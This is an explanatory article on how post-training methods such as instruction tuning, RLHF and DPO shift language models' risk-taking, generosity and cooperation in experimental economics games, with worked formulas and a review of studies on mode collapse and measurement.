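# How instruction tuning and preference training shift language models' economic preferences

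## Base models, chat models and economic preferences

A base language model has learned only to predict the next piece of text from the text before it. Developers turn it into an assistant, or chat model, through further training called post-training. They use post-training to get the model to follow requests, stay polite and avoid harm, but it can also change the model's economic choices, such as whether to take a gamble, how to split a sum of money, or whether to cooperate with a partner who could exploit it. Researchers measure these changes with small games that experimental economists have long used to study people.

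A prompt might ask how much of 10 dollars to put into a bet with a 67 percent chance of losing the stake and a 33 percent chance of winning two and a half times the stake. A chat model will usually reply with an amount, while a base model just continues the text and might produce an amount, the next item of what looks like a questionnaire, or a paragraph about probability. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows the contrast with an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base gives the name and then continues with other officeholders, dates and scraps of web page. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI built on the same base model, gives the name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

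Both models answer the question about the president correctly. The question about the bet has no single correct answer, because the sensible amount depends on how averse the chooser is to losing. Training can change that aversion without anyone intending it.

The shift matters when people act on a model's output. Firms already use models to forecast markets and allocate money, and Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, point out that a firm that has fitted its procedures to one model's attitude to risk can find them poorly suited to the model after an unannounced update. Someone who asks a chat model how to invest their savings faces the same problem and is less likely to notice it.

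### How a base model becomes a chat model

Pretraining is the first stage of training and uses most of the text. It adjusts the model's parameters so that the model gives higher probability to the text that actually comes next in an enormous collection of writing. The collection includes economics textbooks, gambling forums and charity appeals, so the resulting base model can write like someone who is cautious or reckless with money, depending on the prompt.

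Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning, continues the same kind of training on a much smaller set of example requests with good answers. According to Lambert, it mostly changes the format of the model's output, so that the model responds to a question with an answer.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a form of preference training, people compare whole answers to the same request and pick the better one. Developers train a reward model to predict those choices, then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs of answers, raising the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. Both methods give the model negative feedback as well as positive, while instruction tuning gives only positive. Lambert adds that RLHF generalizes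 across domains far better than instruction tuning does. This is a reason to expect RLHF to affect choices about money even if raters never saw a gamble, though it doesn't show in which direction.

A newer stage of training is reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as calculations or code. The model earns a reward for each correct answer. For the bet above, a program can check the expected value but not how much risk to accept. This training might still push a model towards the option with the highest expected value, because it rewards careful arithmetic.

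Many papers refer to instruction tuning and preference training together as "alignment". To measure its effect, researchers give the same task to a base–chat pair, meaning a base model and a post-trained model from the same developer. The leading closed models have no released base version, so most direct evidence comes from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

### Preferences as patterns in choices

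An economic preference is a stable pattern in choices over money or payoffs. Measuring one doesn't require the model to have desires. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) write in *What Do LLMs Want?* that models don't actually want anything, but they still estimate models' preferences using revealed preference theory. Under this theory, an observer can infer what a chooser values from the choices alone, as long as those choices are consistent. If a model picks the safe option and a minute later picks the risky one from the same menu, its choices are mostly noise. Ouyang and colleagues therefore asked each model each question 100 times, and repeated the 10-dollar bet with 100 and 1,000 dollars.

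Cook and colleagues warn that a model whose training data included economics texts may reproduce the textbook solution to a familiar game. Such answers can be consistent and still reflect the training data more than any attitude to the payoffs.

For risk, the usual summary is a utility function with constant relative risk aversion:

u(x) = x^(1−r) / (1−r)

Here x is the payoff and r measures caution (at r = 1 the formula is undefined, and the logarithm of x replaces it). The chooser picks the option with the highest average utility. If r is 0, utility equals money, so only the average payoff matters and the chooser is risk-neutral. If r is above 0, each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before, so a possible loss weighs more than an equal gain and the chooser is risk-averse. If r is negative, the chooser seeks risk. "Constant relative" means that multiplying every payoff by ten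 doesn't change the choice. Someone who bets 3 dollars out of 10 should therefore bet 30 out of 100, and repeating the question at larger stakes can test this.

For concern about other people's money, the standard tool is the model that Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published in 1999. With two players, a chooser's utility is

- own payoff − a × (other's payoff − own payoff), when the chooser is behind;
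- own payoff − b × (own payoff − other's payoff), when the chooser is ahead.

The weight a measures how much the chooser dislikes having less than the other player, and b measures how much the chooser dislikes having more. Fehr and Schmidt assume that a is at least as large as b and that neither is negative. If both are zero, the chooser is purely selfish.

The dictator game shows how b affects giving. One player, the dictator, divides a sum, and the other must accept the division. Suppose the sum is 1 and the dictator gives away a share s of up to one half. The dictator keeps 1 − s and is ahead by 1 − 2s, so utility is (1 − s) − b(1 − 2s), which rearranges to 1 − b + s(2b − 1). If b is above 0.5, 2b − 1 is positive, so each cent given away raises utility until the shares are equal. Giving more than half would lower utility, because the dictator would lose money and also fall behind, so the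 predicted outcome is an equal split. If b is below 0.5, each cent given away lowers utility and the dictator keeps everything. If b is exactly 0.5, every gift from nothing to half gives the same utility.

The formula never predicts a gift of 20 or 30 percent, except at the exact value of b where the giver is indifferent between giving more and giving less, yet people often make such gifts. Because the formula is too simple to reproduce individual choices, estimates of b are best read as a summary of how strongly choices lean towards equality.

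### Gambles

The bet from the opening comes from Gneezy and Potters (1997), in *An Experiment on Risk Taking and Evaluation Periods*, who used an investment task of this kind to show that people take less risk the more often they evaluate their returns. Ouyang and colleagues adapted it for language models. The arithmetic for one dollar staked is

0.33 × 2.50 − 0.67 × 1.00 = 0.155

The bet earns an average of 15.5 cents per dollar invested, so a risk-neutral or risk-seeking chooser would invest all 10 dollars. Investing less suggests risk aversion only if the chooser has read the bet as intended. A chooser could instead read "winning two and a half times the stake" as a total payout that includes the stake. Each dollar would then return only 82.5 cents on average, and a risk-neutral chooser would invest nothing.

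Charness and Gneezy (2007), in *Strong Evidence for Gender Differences in Investment*, collected ten sets of experiments with this task. They include the stake in the payout, so the bet above has a multiplier of 3.5 in their notation. Average investment ranged across studies from 45 to 76 percent of the money for men and from 40 to 60 percent for women. In the study closest to the bet above, with a one-in-three chance of success and the same multiplier, men invested 61 percent on average and women 40 percent. People's choices also depended on wording, so a model whose choice changes with the phrasing resembles people in that respect. In one experiment, the average investment rose from 43 to 74 percent when the instructions mentioned points "to invest in a risky asset" from the start.

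In the Eckel–Grossman task, the chooser picks one of six gambles, each of which pays its low or high amount with equal probability. Ouyang and colleagues used the menu below. The last column, derived from the utility formula, gives the values of r for which each gamble is the best choice.

| Option | Low payoff | High payoff | Average | Best choice if r is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 28 | 28 | 28 | above about 3.5 |
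| B | 24 | 36 | 30 | about 1.2 to 3.5 |
| C | 20 | 44 | 32 | about 0.7 to 1.2 |
| D | 16 | 52 | 34 | about 0.5 to 0.7 |
| E | 12 | 60 | 36 | 0 to about 0.5 |
| F | 2 | 70 | 36 | below 0 |

Options E and F have the same average payoff, so only a chooser who likes risk for its own sake has a reason to prefer F. *The determinants of trust* (Kovacs, Dunaiski and colleagues, 2024) provides a human benchmark. It analyses Trustlab, a large survey experiment with representative samples of adults in Germany, Italy, Japan, Luxembourg, the United Kingdom and the United States, totalling 7,236 people. On a similar menu of six gambles, 30 percent took the sure amount and 11 percent took the riskiest gamble. The average choice in each country was close to the third option.

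These two tasks give different values of r for people. Choosing the third gamble in Trustlab implies an r of roughly 1. By the same formula, someone with an r of 1 would put only about 62 cents of the 10 dollars into the Gneezy–Potters bet. Real investors in that task stake around half, which implies an r of about 0.14. The samples differ, but the gap seems far too wide for that to explain it. A single value of r, for a person or a model, therefore depends on the task used to measure it.

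### Dividing money

The dictator game has the best data on human players. Engel (2011), in *Dictator games*, pooled the experiments published up to then and found that 64 percent of dictators gave something and that the average gift was about 28 percent of the sum. Zhang and Ortmann re-analysed the data in 2014 and found the results robust, except that people give less when the rules also let them take money from the other player. The Trustlab participants were more generous. Kovacs and colleagues report an average gift of 43 percent, with 51 percent of people giving exactly half, 9 percent giving nothing and 8 percent giving everything.

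The ultimatum game adds a veto. A proposer offers a share of the sum, and if the responder rejects it, both get nothing. In experiments, proposers offer about 40 percent on average, and responders reject about 16 percent of offers. A selfish responder would instead accept any positive amount, and a selfish proposer who expected this would offer as little as possible.

The Fehr–Schmidt model explains rejections in the ultimatum game through a, the weight a responder puts on getting less than the proposer. Accepting a share s below one half gives the responder a utility of s − a(1 − 2s), and rejecting gives zero, so the responder accepts only if s is at least a/(1 + 2a). If a = 1, that threshold is one third. Offers are harder to interpret, since a proposer may offer 40 percent out of fairness or from fear of rejection. The dictator game removes that fear because the recipient cannot reject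 the offer, so researchers like to run the two games together.

### Trust and cooperation

In the trust game, a sender and a receiver start with 10 dollars each. The sender passes on any part of the 10, the experimenter triples it, and the receiver sends back as much as they like. If both are selfish, the receiver returns nothing and the sender, foreseeing this, sends nothing. In *Trust games*, Johnson and Mislin (2011) gathered 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants. Senders passed on 50 percent of their money on average, and receivers returned 37 percent of what was available. Because the money was tripled, senders got back 1.11 dollars for each dollar sent, so they made only a small profit on average. Averages differ a lot between studies. Their earlier working paper, *Cultures of Kindness*, cites one study in which senders passed on 31 percent and another in which they passed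 on 76 percent. Differences in experimental procedure accounted for about 40 percent of the variation in sending.

Sending money reflects generosity as well as trust. In Trustlab, senders passed on 60 percent of their money. Kovacs and colleagues found that a person's gift in the dictator game explained 12.5 percent of the variation in how much people sent, while the return the person expected explained 6.6 percent. If a chat model sends more than its base model, generosity is at least as good a first guess at the reason as confidence in the partner.

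In the prisoner's dilemma, each player either cooperates or defects. Suppose two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own. Inequality aversion can make cooperation the better choice against a cooperator. A player who puts weight b on being ahead gets 3 from cooperating and 5 − 5b from defecting, so cooperating is better once b exceeds 0.4. Against a defector, defecting is still better for any weight a of zero or more on being behind. Such a player therefore cooperates only when they expect the other to cooperate. Human cooperation rates depend heavily on the payoffs, the number of rounds and whether the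 players can talk, so no single figure is a good benchmark.

A public goods game extends the same conflict to a group. In the Trustlab version, four people have 10 units each and may contribute any part to a joint project. The experimenter multiplies the total by 1.6 and divides it equally, so each unit contributed returns 0.4 to the contributor and 1.6 to the group. If everyone contributes everything, each ends with 16. If nobody contributes, each keeps 10. If three contribute everything and the fourth nothing, the fourth ends with 22. Kovacs and colleagues asked people what they would contribute at each possible average contribution by the others. Like the inequality-averse player in the prisoner's dilemma, 82 percent of participants gave more as the others gave more. Another 15 percent gave the same amount regardless, and 3 percent gave less as the others gave more.

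### More prosocial, more egalitarian or more like people

Saying that post-training made a model "fairer" could mean that it became more prosocial, more egalitarian or more human-like. A prosocial chooser gives up some of its own payoff to benefit someone else. An egalitarian chooser gives up some of its own payoff to reduce inequality, whether it has more or less than the other party. A human-like chooser makes the choices people make, including selfish ones.

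Suppose a base model gives away 20 percent in the dictator game and its chat version gives away 50 percent. The chat model is more prosocial and more egalitarian, but whether it is more human-like depends on which human data it is compared with. Post-training moved the model further from the 28 percent given in Engel's pooled experiments, increasing the gap from 8 points to 22, but closer to the 43 percent given in Trustlab, reducing the gap from 23 points to 7.

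Prosocial and egalitarian preferences can just as easily favor different choices. A model that goes on to give away 80 percent has become more prosocial but less egalitarian, because the other player now gets 60 points more than it does. A responder who rejects an offer of 20 percent in the ultimatum game makes an egalitarian choice that is not prosocial, because the rejection removes a 60-point gap but leaves both players with nothing.

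To be human-like, a model should also match the spread of people's choices, not just their average. A model that gives exactly 43 percent every time matches the Trustlab mean but resembles hardly anyone in the sample, where half the people split equally and others kept everything or gave it all away. On the menu of gambles, a model that always takes the sure amount matches only the 30 percent of people who did the same.

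## How post-training changes the probability of a choice

A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer in the dictator game, and the software that runs the model usually draws one answer at random according to those probabilities. If the model gives away half the money in 30 runs out of 100, the probability of that gift is about 0.30. Each stage of post-training changes these probabilities by a different rule.

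A hypothetical base model shows how the rules differ. It has 100 dollars to divide and three possible answers. It keeps everything with probability 0.45, gives 20 dollars with probability 0.25 and gives 50 dollars with probability 0.30, so its average gift is 20 dollars.

### Instruction tuning copies the demonstrations

Instruction tuning minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the demonstrated answer. The average over many demonstrations is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the shares of each answer in the data. If 70 percent of the demonstrations show an equal split of 100 dollars and 30 percent show keeping everything, a model trained to the minimum gives 50 dollars with probability 0.70 and nothing with probability 0.30. The base model's original behaviour affects these probabilities only if training stops before the minimum.

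Lambert describes instruction tuning as updating each token (a word or piece of a word) and RLHF as adjusting the whole answer. In a 60-word demonstration that ends with a gift of 50 dollars, the amount takes up only one or two tokens. A rater comparing two complete answers judges the amount, explanation and tone together, and the reward model is trained on that combined judgement.

### Preference training tilts the starting model

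In RLHF, developers want answers that score well, but the reward model is only a rough stand-in for the raters' judgement. A language model that chases the score too hard ends up exploiting the reward model's mistakes. The usual remedy is a penalty for moving away from the starting model, so training maximises

average reward − β × KL(π, π0)

Here π is the set of probabilities of the model in training, and π0 is that of the starting model. The starting model is normally the instruction-tuned model, but the invented example skips instruction tuning and starts from the base model. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(x)/π0(x)) over the answers x that the model in training gives. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same and positive otherwise. The number β sets how large the penalty is for moving away from the starting model.

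The probabilities that maximise this quantity are

π*(x) = π0(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where r(x) is the reward for answer x. (In the utility formula for gambles, x was a payoff and r measured caution.) Z is the sum of π0(x) · exp(r(x)/β) over all answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Without Z, the same result reads π*(x) ∝ π0(x) · exp(r(x)/β), where ∝ means "proportional to".

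The derivation takes three steps, which Lambert sets out in more detail.

1. Write the quantity to maximise as a single average under π, the average of r(x) − β log(π(x)/π0(x)).
2. Since r(x) equals β log exp(r(x)/β), that expression equals −β log[π(x) / (π0(x) · exp(r(x)/β))].
3. The denominator inside the logarithm is Z · π*(x), so the whole average becomes β log Z − β × KL(π, π*).

Training can't change Z, and a KL divergence is never negative. The maximum therefore occurs when KL(π, π*) is zero, which happens only when π equals π*.

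Suppose that the reward model scores keeping everything at 0, giving 20 dollars at 0.5 and an equal split at 1, and that β is 0.25. These numbers are also invented.

| Answer | Starting probability | Reward | exp(r/β) | Product | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 0.45 | 0 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| Give 20 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 7.39 | 1.85 | 0.10 |
| Give 50 | 0.30 | 1 | 54.60 | 16.38 | 0.88 |

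The products add up to 18.68, and dividing each by this sum gives the last column. The average gift rises from 20 dollars to about 46, and the standard deviation of the gift falls from about 21 dollars to about 11.

The average gift can rise without the spread narrowing. When β is 1, the average rises to only 29 dollars and the standard deviation stays at about 21. When β is 0.1, the average is almost 50 dollars and the standard deviation is about 2. A researcher who sees only the average can't tell whether the model has become a little more generous in every run or has stopped giving selfish answers.

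For any two answers a and b, Z cancels out, which leaves

π*(a)/π*(b) = π0(a)/π0(b) × exp((r(a) − r(b))/β)

The first factor comes from the starting model and the second comes from the raters' judgements. The starting model matters most when raters are nearly indifferent between the answers. In the starting model, the equal split is two thirds as likely as keeping everything. A reward gap of 1 in favour of the equal split multiplies that ratio by about 55, so the starting model hardly matters. A gap of 0.1 multiplies it by only 1.5, which makes the two answers about equally likely.

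### DPO reaches the same optimum without a reward model

Direct preference optimization turns the formula round. If π* is the optimum for some reward, that reward must be

r(x) = β log(π*(x)/π0(x)) + β log Z

Most preference training assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a rater prefers a to b is 1/(1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b)))). This expression uses only the difference between the two rewards, so the term with Z cancels. The result depends only on the probabilities that the model in training and the starting model assign to a and b. DPO adjusts the model in training to fit the raters' choices as well as possible.

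In the invented example, the equal split has a reward 1 point higher than keeping everything, so about 73 percent of comparisons favour it. Putting the final probabilities into the formula for the reward gives the same 1-point gap. RLHF and DPO therefore have the same target if the pairs of answers cover all possible choices and training runs to the end.

Actual DPO runs depart from this ideal. Lambert notes that DPO only widens the gap between the chosen and the rejected answer, and often lowers the probability of both, with a larger drop for the rejected one. Some researchers think the lost probability goes to answers that are not in the training pairs. If so, a model trained to prefer equal splits to selfish ones might start giving 30 or 80 dollars, though nobody seems to have tested this in a money game.

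### Why the spread shrinks

In the example, 73 percent of comparisons favour the equal split over keeping everything, and 27 percent favour keeping everything. The trained model chooses the equal split about 36 times as often as it keeps everything, a ratio of roughly 97 to 3, so its choices reflect almost none of the disagreement in the comparisons.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme form of this loss "preference collapse". In their simplest case, which has no penalty, an answer that 51 percent of raters prefer gets a slightly higher reward, and maximising the average reward puts all the probability on it. The penalty prevents this total loss but doesn't restore the raters' proportions, because it pulls the model towards the starting model's probabilities. This bias remains even if the reward model represents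 the raters perfectly, and stopping training early doesn't fully remove it because the training target itself is biased.

Their alternative makes the probability of each answer proportional to exp(r(x)), so that the model reproduces the raters' disagreements. In the dictator example, this would give 19, 31 and 51 percent, with an average gift of about 31 dollars. Xiao and colleagues replace the usual penalty with a bonus for varied answers. Their first version produced unnatural text when they trained OPT-1.3B, a small model, so they restricted the bonus to answers that resemble ordinary language. The distance between the model's probabilities and the reward model's preferences was then 0.68, compared with 1.16 under standard RLHF. For the larger Llama-2-7B, it was 1.57 compared with 2.23, so most of the mismatch remained in both models.

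It makes sense for a model that simulates survey respondents to reproduce their disagreement. This is harder to justify when a user asks how to invest their savings, because they could get the minority's advice by chance.

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly that penalised reinforcement learning produces narrow output when it works correctly, because the optimal distribution is itself highly concentrated. Switching to a better optimisation algorithm therefore doesn't help. They identify two common conditions under which this happens, a weak penalty and equal rewards for several answers. The invented dictator example with β at 0.1 illustrates the weak penalty.

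The six-gamble menu from the Eckel–Grossman task illustrates the second. Options E and F both have the highest average payoff, 36, but F is riskier. If a program rewards any choice with the highest average, E and F get the same reward, so training doesn't change the ratio between their probabilities. A model that chose E nine times as often as F before training still does so afterward, and it almost never chooses the other four options. GX-Chen and colleagues propose rescaling the rewards so that every high-scoring kind of answer gets substantial probability. They report that language models trained this way produce more varied output and perform better.

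Without a penalty, the outcome for E and F could be more extreme. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) analyses a simplified model of training on checkable answers, with no penalty and with each kind of answer adjusted independently. If one correct answer starts out more likely than the others, training drives its probability towards 1, even though the others earn the same reward. Option E would then displace F completely. The analysis leaves out the shared parameters that link answers in a real model, and how close a real run with a small penalty comes to this result has to be measured.

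*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that every answer the starting model could give keeps some probability at the optimum, and concludes that the penalty prevents collapse. The proof follows directly from the formula, but that probability can be tiny. With β at 0.1, the invented model keeps everything in about 7 runs out of 100,000, so a researcher who repeats the question 100 times would almost certainly never see it do so.

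Researchers also disagree about the cause. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the narrowing to maximising average reward, which the penalty only resists, while Xiao and colleagues attribute a model's failure to match its raters' preferences to the penalty itself. Each explanation is right about a different effect, since dividing the reward by a small β sharpens the distribution and multiplying by π0 skews it towards the starting model's habits. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also predicts qualitatively that, when a model cannot represent the ideal distribution exactly, a weak penalty can push it towards a handful of acceptable answers.

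For economic choices, the narrowing would favour whatever raters approve of. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) suggest that this is one reason chat models predict people's play in repeated games worse than base models do.

### Comparing stages and orders

The formulas describe training that reaches its optimum, so they need checking against real training runs. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained three base models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B-Base and OLMo-2-7B) on survey questions about opinions. They chose questions on which the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, disagree, and varied one group's share of the answers from 0 to 100 percent in steps of ten points.

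Every model went through instruction tuning first. Some then went through DPO, some through group relative policy optimization (GRPO), and some through both, in either order, which makes five training paths including instruction tuning alone. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to the same question and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. The researchers balanced the data in every stage before the last so that differences would come from the final stage, except where they were studying the removal of an existing preference.

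On questions that the training data covered, models trained by all five paths sided with the majority group more often than its share of the answers. On new questions the models moved in the same direction, but less. Letting the models reason before answering brought the results close to the actual mix of opinions.

The two training paths that ended in GRPO exaggerated less than instruction tuning alone or the paths that ended in DPO. The path had a larger effect than the choice of model or the attribute that divided the groups (party, education or religion). Liu and colleagues suggest that GRPO loses its training signal when most of the sampled answers agree, because their rewards then barely differ. DPO keeps its signal because it compares fixed pairs of answers.

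The formula for π* explains part of this exaggeration. If 60 percent of comparisons favour answer a, the reward gap is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If the starting model is equally likely to choose either answer and β is 0.25, the trained model would choose a in about 84 percent of cases. The exaggeration after instruction tuning is harder to explain, because a model that minimises the instruction-tuning loss should reproduce the mix of answers in its training data. The exaggeration persists when the researchers use the full probabilities, so it doesn't come from counting only the most probable answer. It also appears on the training examples.

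A second experiment tested whether further training could undo an existing preference. The researchers gave copies of Llama-3.1-8B party preferences ranging from fully Republican to almost fully Democratic, then trained them again on different mixes of answers favoring each party. Instruction tuning on a roughly balanced mix removed the preference whatever the starting point. DPO on a balanced mix left the models close to where they began, and undoing an extreme preference took a clear majority of opposing answers. On some training paths, GRPO couldn't restore balance with any mix.

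The contrast between instruction tuning and DPO follows from the formulas. The optimum for instruction tuning doesn't depend on the starting model, while the optimum for DPO includes the starting model's probabilities as a factor. If the comparisons favour each side equally often, the rewards are equal and DPO leaves the old ratio unchanged. With β again at 0.25, a model that favours one side 90 to 10 would need about 63 percent of comparisons to favour the other side to reach 50 to 50.

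In *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-Offs in Language Models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tracked a different kind of preference during training. In their task, somebody has baked a cake, an expert privately rates it from one to five stars, and the model picks what the expert would say from eight options such as "not amazing". From these choices, the researchers estimate the weights the model places on being informative, on making the listener feel good, and on appearing to strike a certain balance between the two. Economists infer the weight a person places on someone else's payoff in much the same way.

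The experiments covered every combination of two starting models, two feedback datasets and two training methods, DPO and proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. In all eight combinations, the largest shifts came in the first quarter of preference training. Training on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, which emphasises helpfulness and harmlessness, increased the weight on the listener's feelings. Training on UltraFeedback, which a model rated, increased the weight on being informative. With both datasets, Qwen put more weight on being informative than Llama throughout. The choice between DPO and PPO made little difference to most of the weights.

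Murthy and colleagues conclude that the starting model may matter more than the feedback or the algorithm. But they started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which are already chat models, so the starting model's influence could come from Alibaba's and Meta's own post-training as easily as from pretraining. The comparison of algorithms is also weak, because each ran for a single pass through the data and the reward model for PPO was trained partly on the same two datasets that DPO used.

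The two studies measured different things, which may explain why they seem to disagree about the starting model. Liu and colleagues trained their models on reworded versions of questions they asked afterwards, so the reward gap in the formula was probably large. Murthy and colleagues trained their models on general conversation and tested them on questions about cakes, so the gap between two of the test answers was probably small, which gives the starting model more influence. This explanation is inferred from the formula, and neither team tested it. It fits Lambert's judgement that the starting model and the data matter far more than the choice among DPO-like algorithms.

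Together, the results suggest that the training data determine the direction of the shift, the starting model matters most where the data are weak or indirect, and the algorithm affects how far the shift goes and how easily later training can reverse it. They are not precise enough to assign a percentage to each factor. Neither study includes a gamble, a sum to divide or a game. Liu and colleagues also didn't score their base models before post-training, so even their results compare training paths with each other, not base models with chat models.

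The narrowing also can't simply be attributed to one stage. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, examined an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3.1 model after each stage. Instruction tuning and DPO increased the number of dimensions that the model's internal representations use, and reinforcement learning on checkable answers reduced it. After reinforcement learning, the model solved more competition mathematics problems than before when it had 16 attempts at each, but fewer when it had 256. It had become more reliable and less varied, which agrees with GX-Chen and colleagues but is hard to reconcile with the finding that paths ending in GRPO exaggerate opinions least. Mathematics problems have correct answers and opinion questions don't, so we can't safely infer from either result how a model will behave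 in a dictator game.

### How text without money can change choices about money

Most post-training data contain no gambles and no money to divide, but they can still change a model's economic choices because the same parameters produce its answers to every prompt. Training a model to write kinder emails, for example, also changes the probabilities of its gifts in the dictator game. The formula applies to one prompt at a time, so it doesn't determine the direction of that change.

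One plausible reason post-training shifts models toward equal splits and safe options is that raters judge whole answers and may prefer considerate wording and warnings about risk. In the pretraining text, people who write considerately may also tend to share, and people who give warnings may tend to avoid bets. If the model learned these associations, making the wording more likely would also make such choices more likely. This explanation is conjecture, but it fits the finding by Ouyang and colleagues that models fine-tuned on helpful, harmless and honest answers became more cautious with money. It also fits the cake experiment, in which feedback on ordinary conversations changed how much weight the model gave another person's feelings.

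Liu and colleagues found indirect evidence for a broader kind of transfer. They took pairs of models with opposite opinions and had each answer 5,000 questions from a standard test of common sense, general knowledge or school mathematics. They then fine-tuned smaller models on those answers alone. The smaller models picked up the opinions of the model that supplied their training data. When the researchers grouped the results by training path, test, attribute or small model, the effect appeared in every group, including small models from a different model family. The mathematics answers were free text, so a habit of picking certain option numbers can't fully explain the effect.

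Developers often use one model's answers to train another. According to Lambert, the preference data for both Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 pair a chosen answer from Qwen 3 32B with a rejected one from the much smaller Qwen 3 0.6B. If attitudes to money transfer between models as opinions did, a chat model could pick up another model's generosity or caution from data about cooking and code, though this too is conjecture. Researchers could test it directly by training one model to be generous and another to be selfish, fine-tuning a copy of a third model on each one's answers to mathematics problems, and having both copies play the dictator game.

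## Measuring preferences in base and chat models

A researcher comparing a base model with its chat model in the dictator game needs a usable answer from both. The base model may continue the prompt without naming an amount, while the chat model may decline to choose, list considerations on both sides, or work out what would suit the user. Because the base model is continuing a text and the chat model is helping a user, different answers don't necessarily reflect different attitudes to money.

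Researchers can reduce this mismatch by making the answer start at a fixed position. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) asked base and chat models for a random whole number. The base models saw two worked examples followed by "A:", so a number was the natural continuation. The chat models got the request in their chat template, the markers that separate the user's turn from the assistant's, and Ansari started their reply with "Answer: ", a technique called prefilling. In the default format, a small Qwen3 model opened its reply with the marker for a block of reasoning more than 99.9 percent of the time, so the probability of a number at that position was practically zero. Ansari switched the reasoning off.

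### Sampling answers

The simplest way to measure a model's choices is to send the same prompt many times, each in a fresh session, and count the answers. With 100 runs, a share of 30 percent has a standard error of nearly 5 percentage points, so a chat model that splits the money equally in 36 runs may not differ from a base model that does so in 30.

The counts also depend on the temperature at which answers are sampled. The sampling software raises each token's probability to the power 1/temperature and rescales the results to add up to 1. A model that chooses between two options 60 to 40 at a temperature of 1 would choose 69 to 31 at 0.5, and near zero it would always pick the likelier option. Two models sampled at different temperatures can therefore seem to have different preferences when only the setting differs.

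Sampling works on closed models and captures the whole written reply, including any reasoning before the choice. The researcher then has to turn each reply into a number and decide how to handle refusals. Suppose a base model takes the safe gamble in 50 runs and the risky one in 50, while its chat version takes the safe one in 50, takes the risky one in 20 and refuses in 30. If the researcher drops the refusals, the safe share rises from 50 to 71 percent, even though both models took the safe gamble equally often. The chat model's fewer risky choices might reflect caution about money or a rule against giving financial advice, and the percentage alone can't show which.

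### Reading token probabilities

Open-weight models allow a more direct measurement. The researcher ends the prompt just before the choice, runs the model once, and reads the probability of each possible answer as the next token. Shapira and colleagues ended their prompts with the beginning of a structured record whose next entry had to be the decision. For a choice between accepting and rejecting an offer, they computed

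p(accept) / (p(accept) + p(reject))

This removes sampling error, but it can make a meaningless answer look precise. If "accept" has probability 0.06 and "reject" 0.02, the formula gives 75 percent acceptance, even though the model would write something else 92 percent of the time. Shapira and colleagues therefore excluded a pair from a game if either model put an average of less than 80 percent of its probability on the answer tokens. The check mattered most for base models. When the researchers replaced the structured ending with a looser one, the share of probability on the answer tokens fell from about 90 percent to below 10 percent.

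Sums of money need more care, because one amount can be the beginning of another. A model that has written "5" may stop there or go on to "50". Ansari therefore multiplied the probabilities of all the tokens in a number by the probability that the model then stops. He also added the probabilities of the versions with and without a leading space, which many models treat as different tokens. The results closely matched 5,000 sampled answers from one model, where the most common number had a computed probability of 0.579 and a sampled frequency of 0.587.

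A chat model's first-token probabilities can differ from the answer it writes. *My Answer is C* (2024) compares the two on multiple-choice questions and finds large mismatches in instruction-tuned models, especially where a refusal is likely. The written answers also depended less on the format of the prompt. *Look at the Text* (2024) likewise finds written answers more robust than first-token readings and recommends inspecting the text. Prefilling the start of the reply avoids part of the problem by preventing a preamble, but it also suppresses refusals, which are part of how a chat model behaves. A careful study would measure both first-token probabilities and written answers and report where they disagree.

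Prompt format also complicates the comparison, because a base model normally gets plain text and a chat model gets its template. Shapira and colleagues added two controls, one giving both models plain text and the other giving both the chat template. The base models still predicted people's choices in repeated games better, by 5.0 to 1 with plain text and 5.3 to 1 with the template. Neither format suits both models, so each control alone could favour one of them. Because the two results agree, format is unlikely to explain the base models' lead.

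### Habits that have nothing to do with money

Post-training changes how models pick numbers even when nothing is at stake. In all 15 of Ansari's base–chat pairs, the chat model's choices were further from uniform. When he asked for a number from 1 to N and left out the endpoints, base models chose multiples of 10 about as often as expected by chance, while chat models almost never did. If the same pattern appeared when models were asked to divide 100 dollars, it could change how much they give without any change in generosity. Nobody seems to have checked this, though asking each model for a random amount between 0 and 100 dollars would be a simple control.

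In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o to answer A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, and it answered A in all 200 runs. Yet it could describe the 70–30 distribution correctly in a single reply. The researchers measured the error by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities, so 0 is a perfect match. Across five tasks, the distance averaged at least 0.43 whenever the model had to produce one answer at a time, and 0.03 when it described the distribution.

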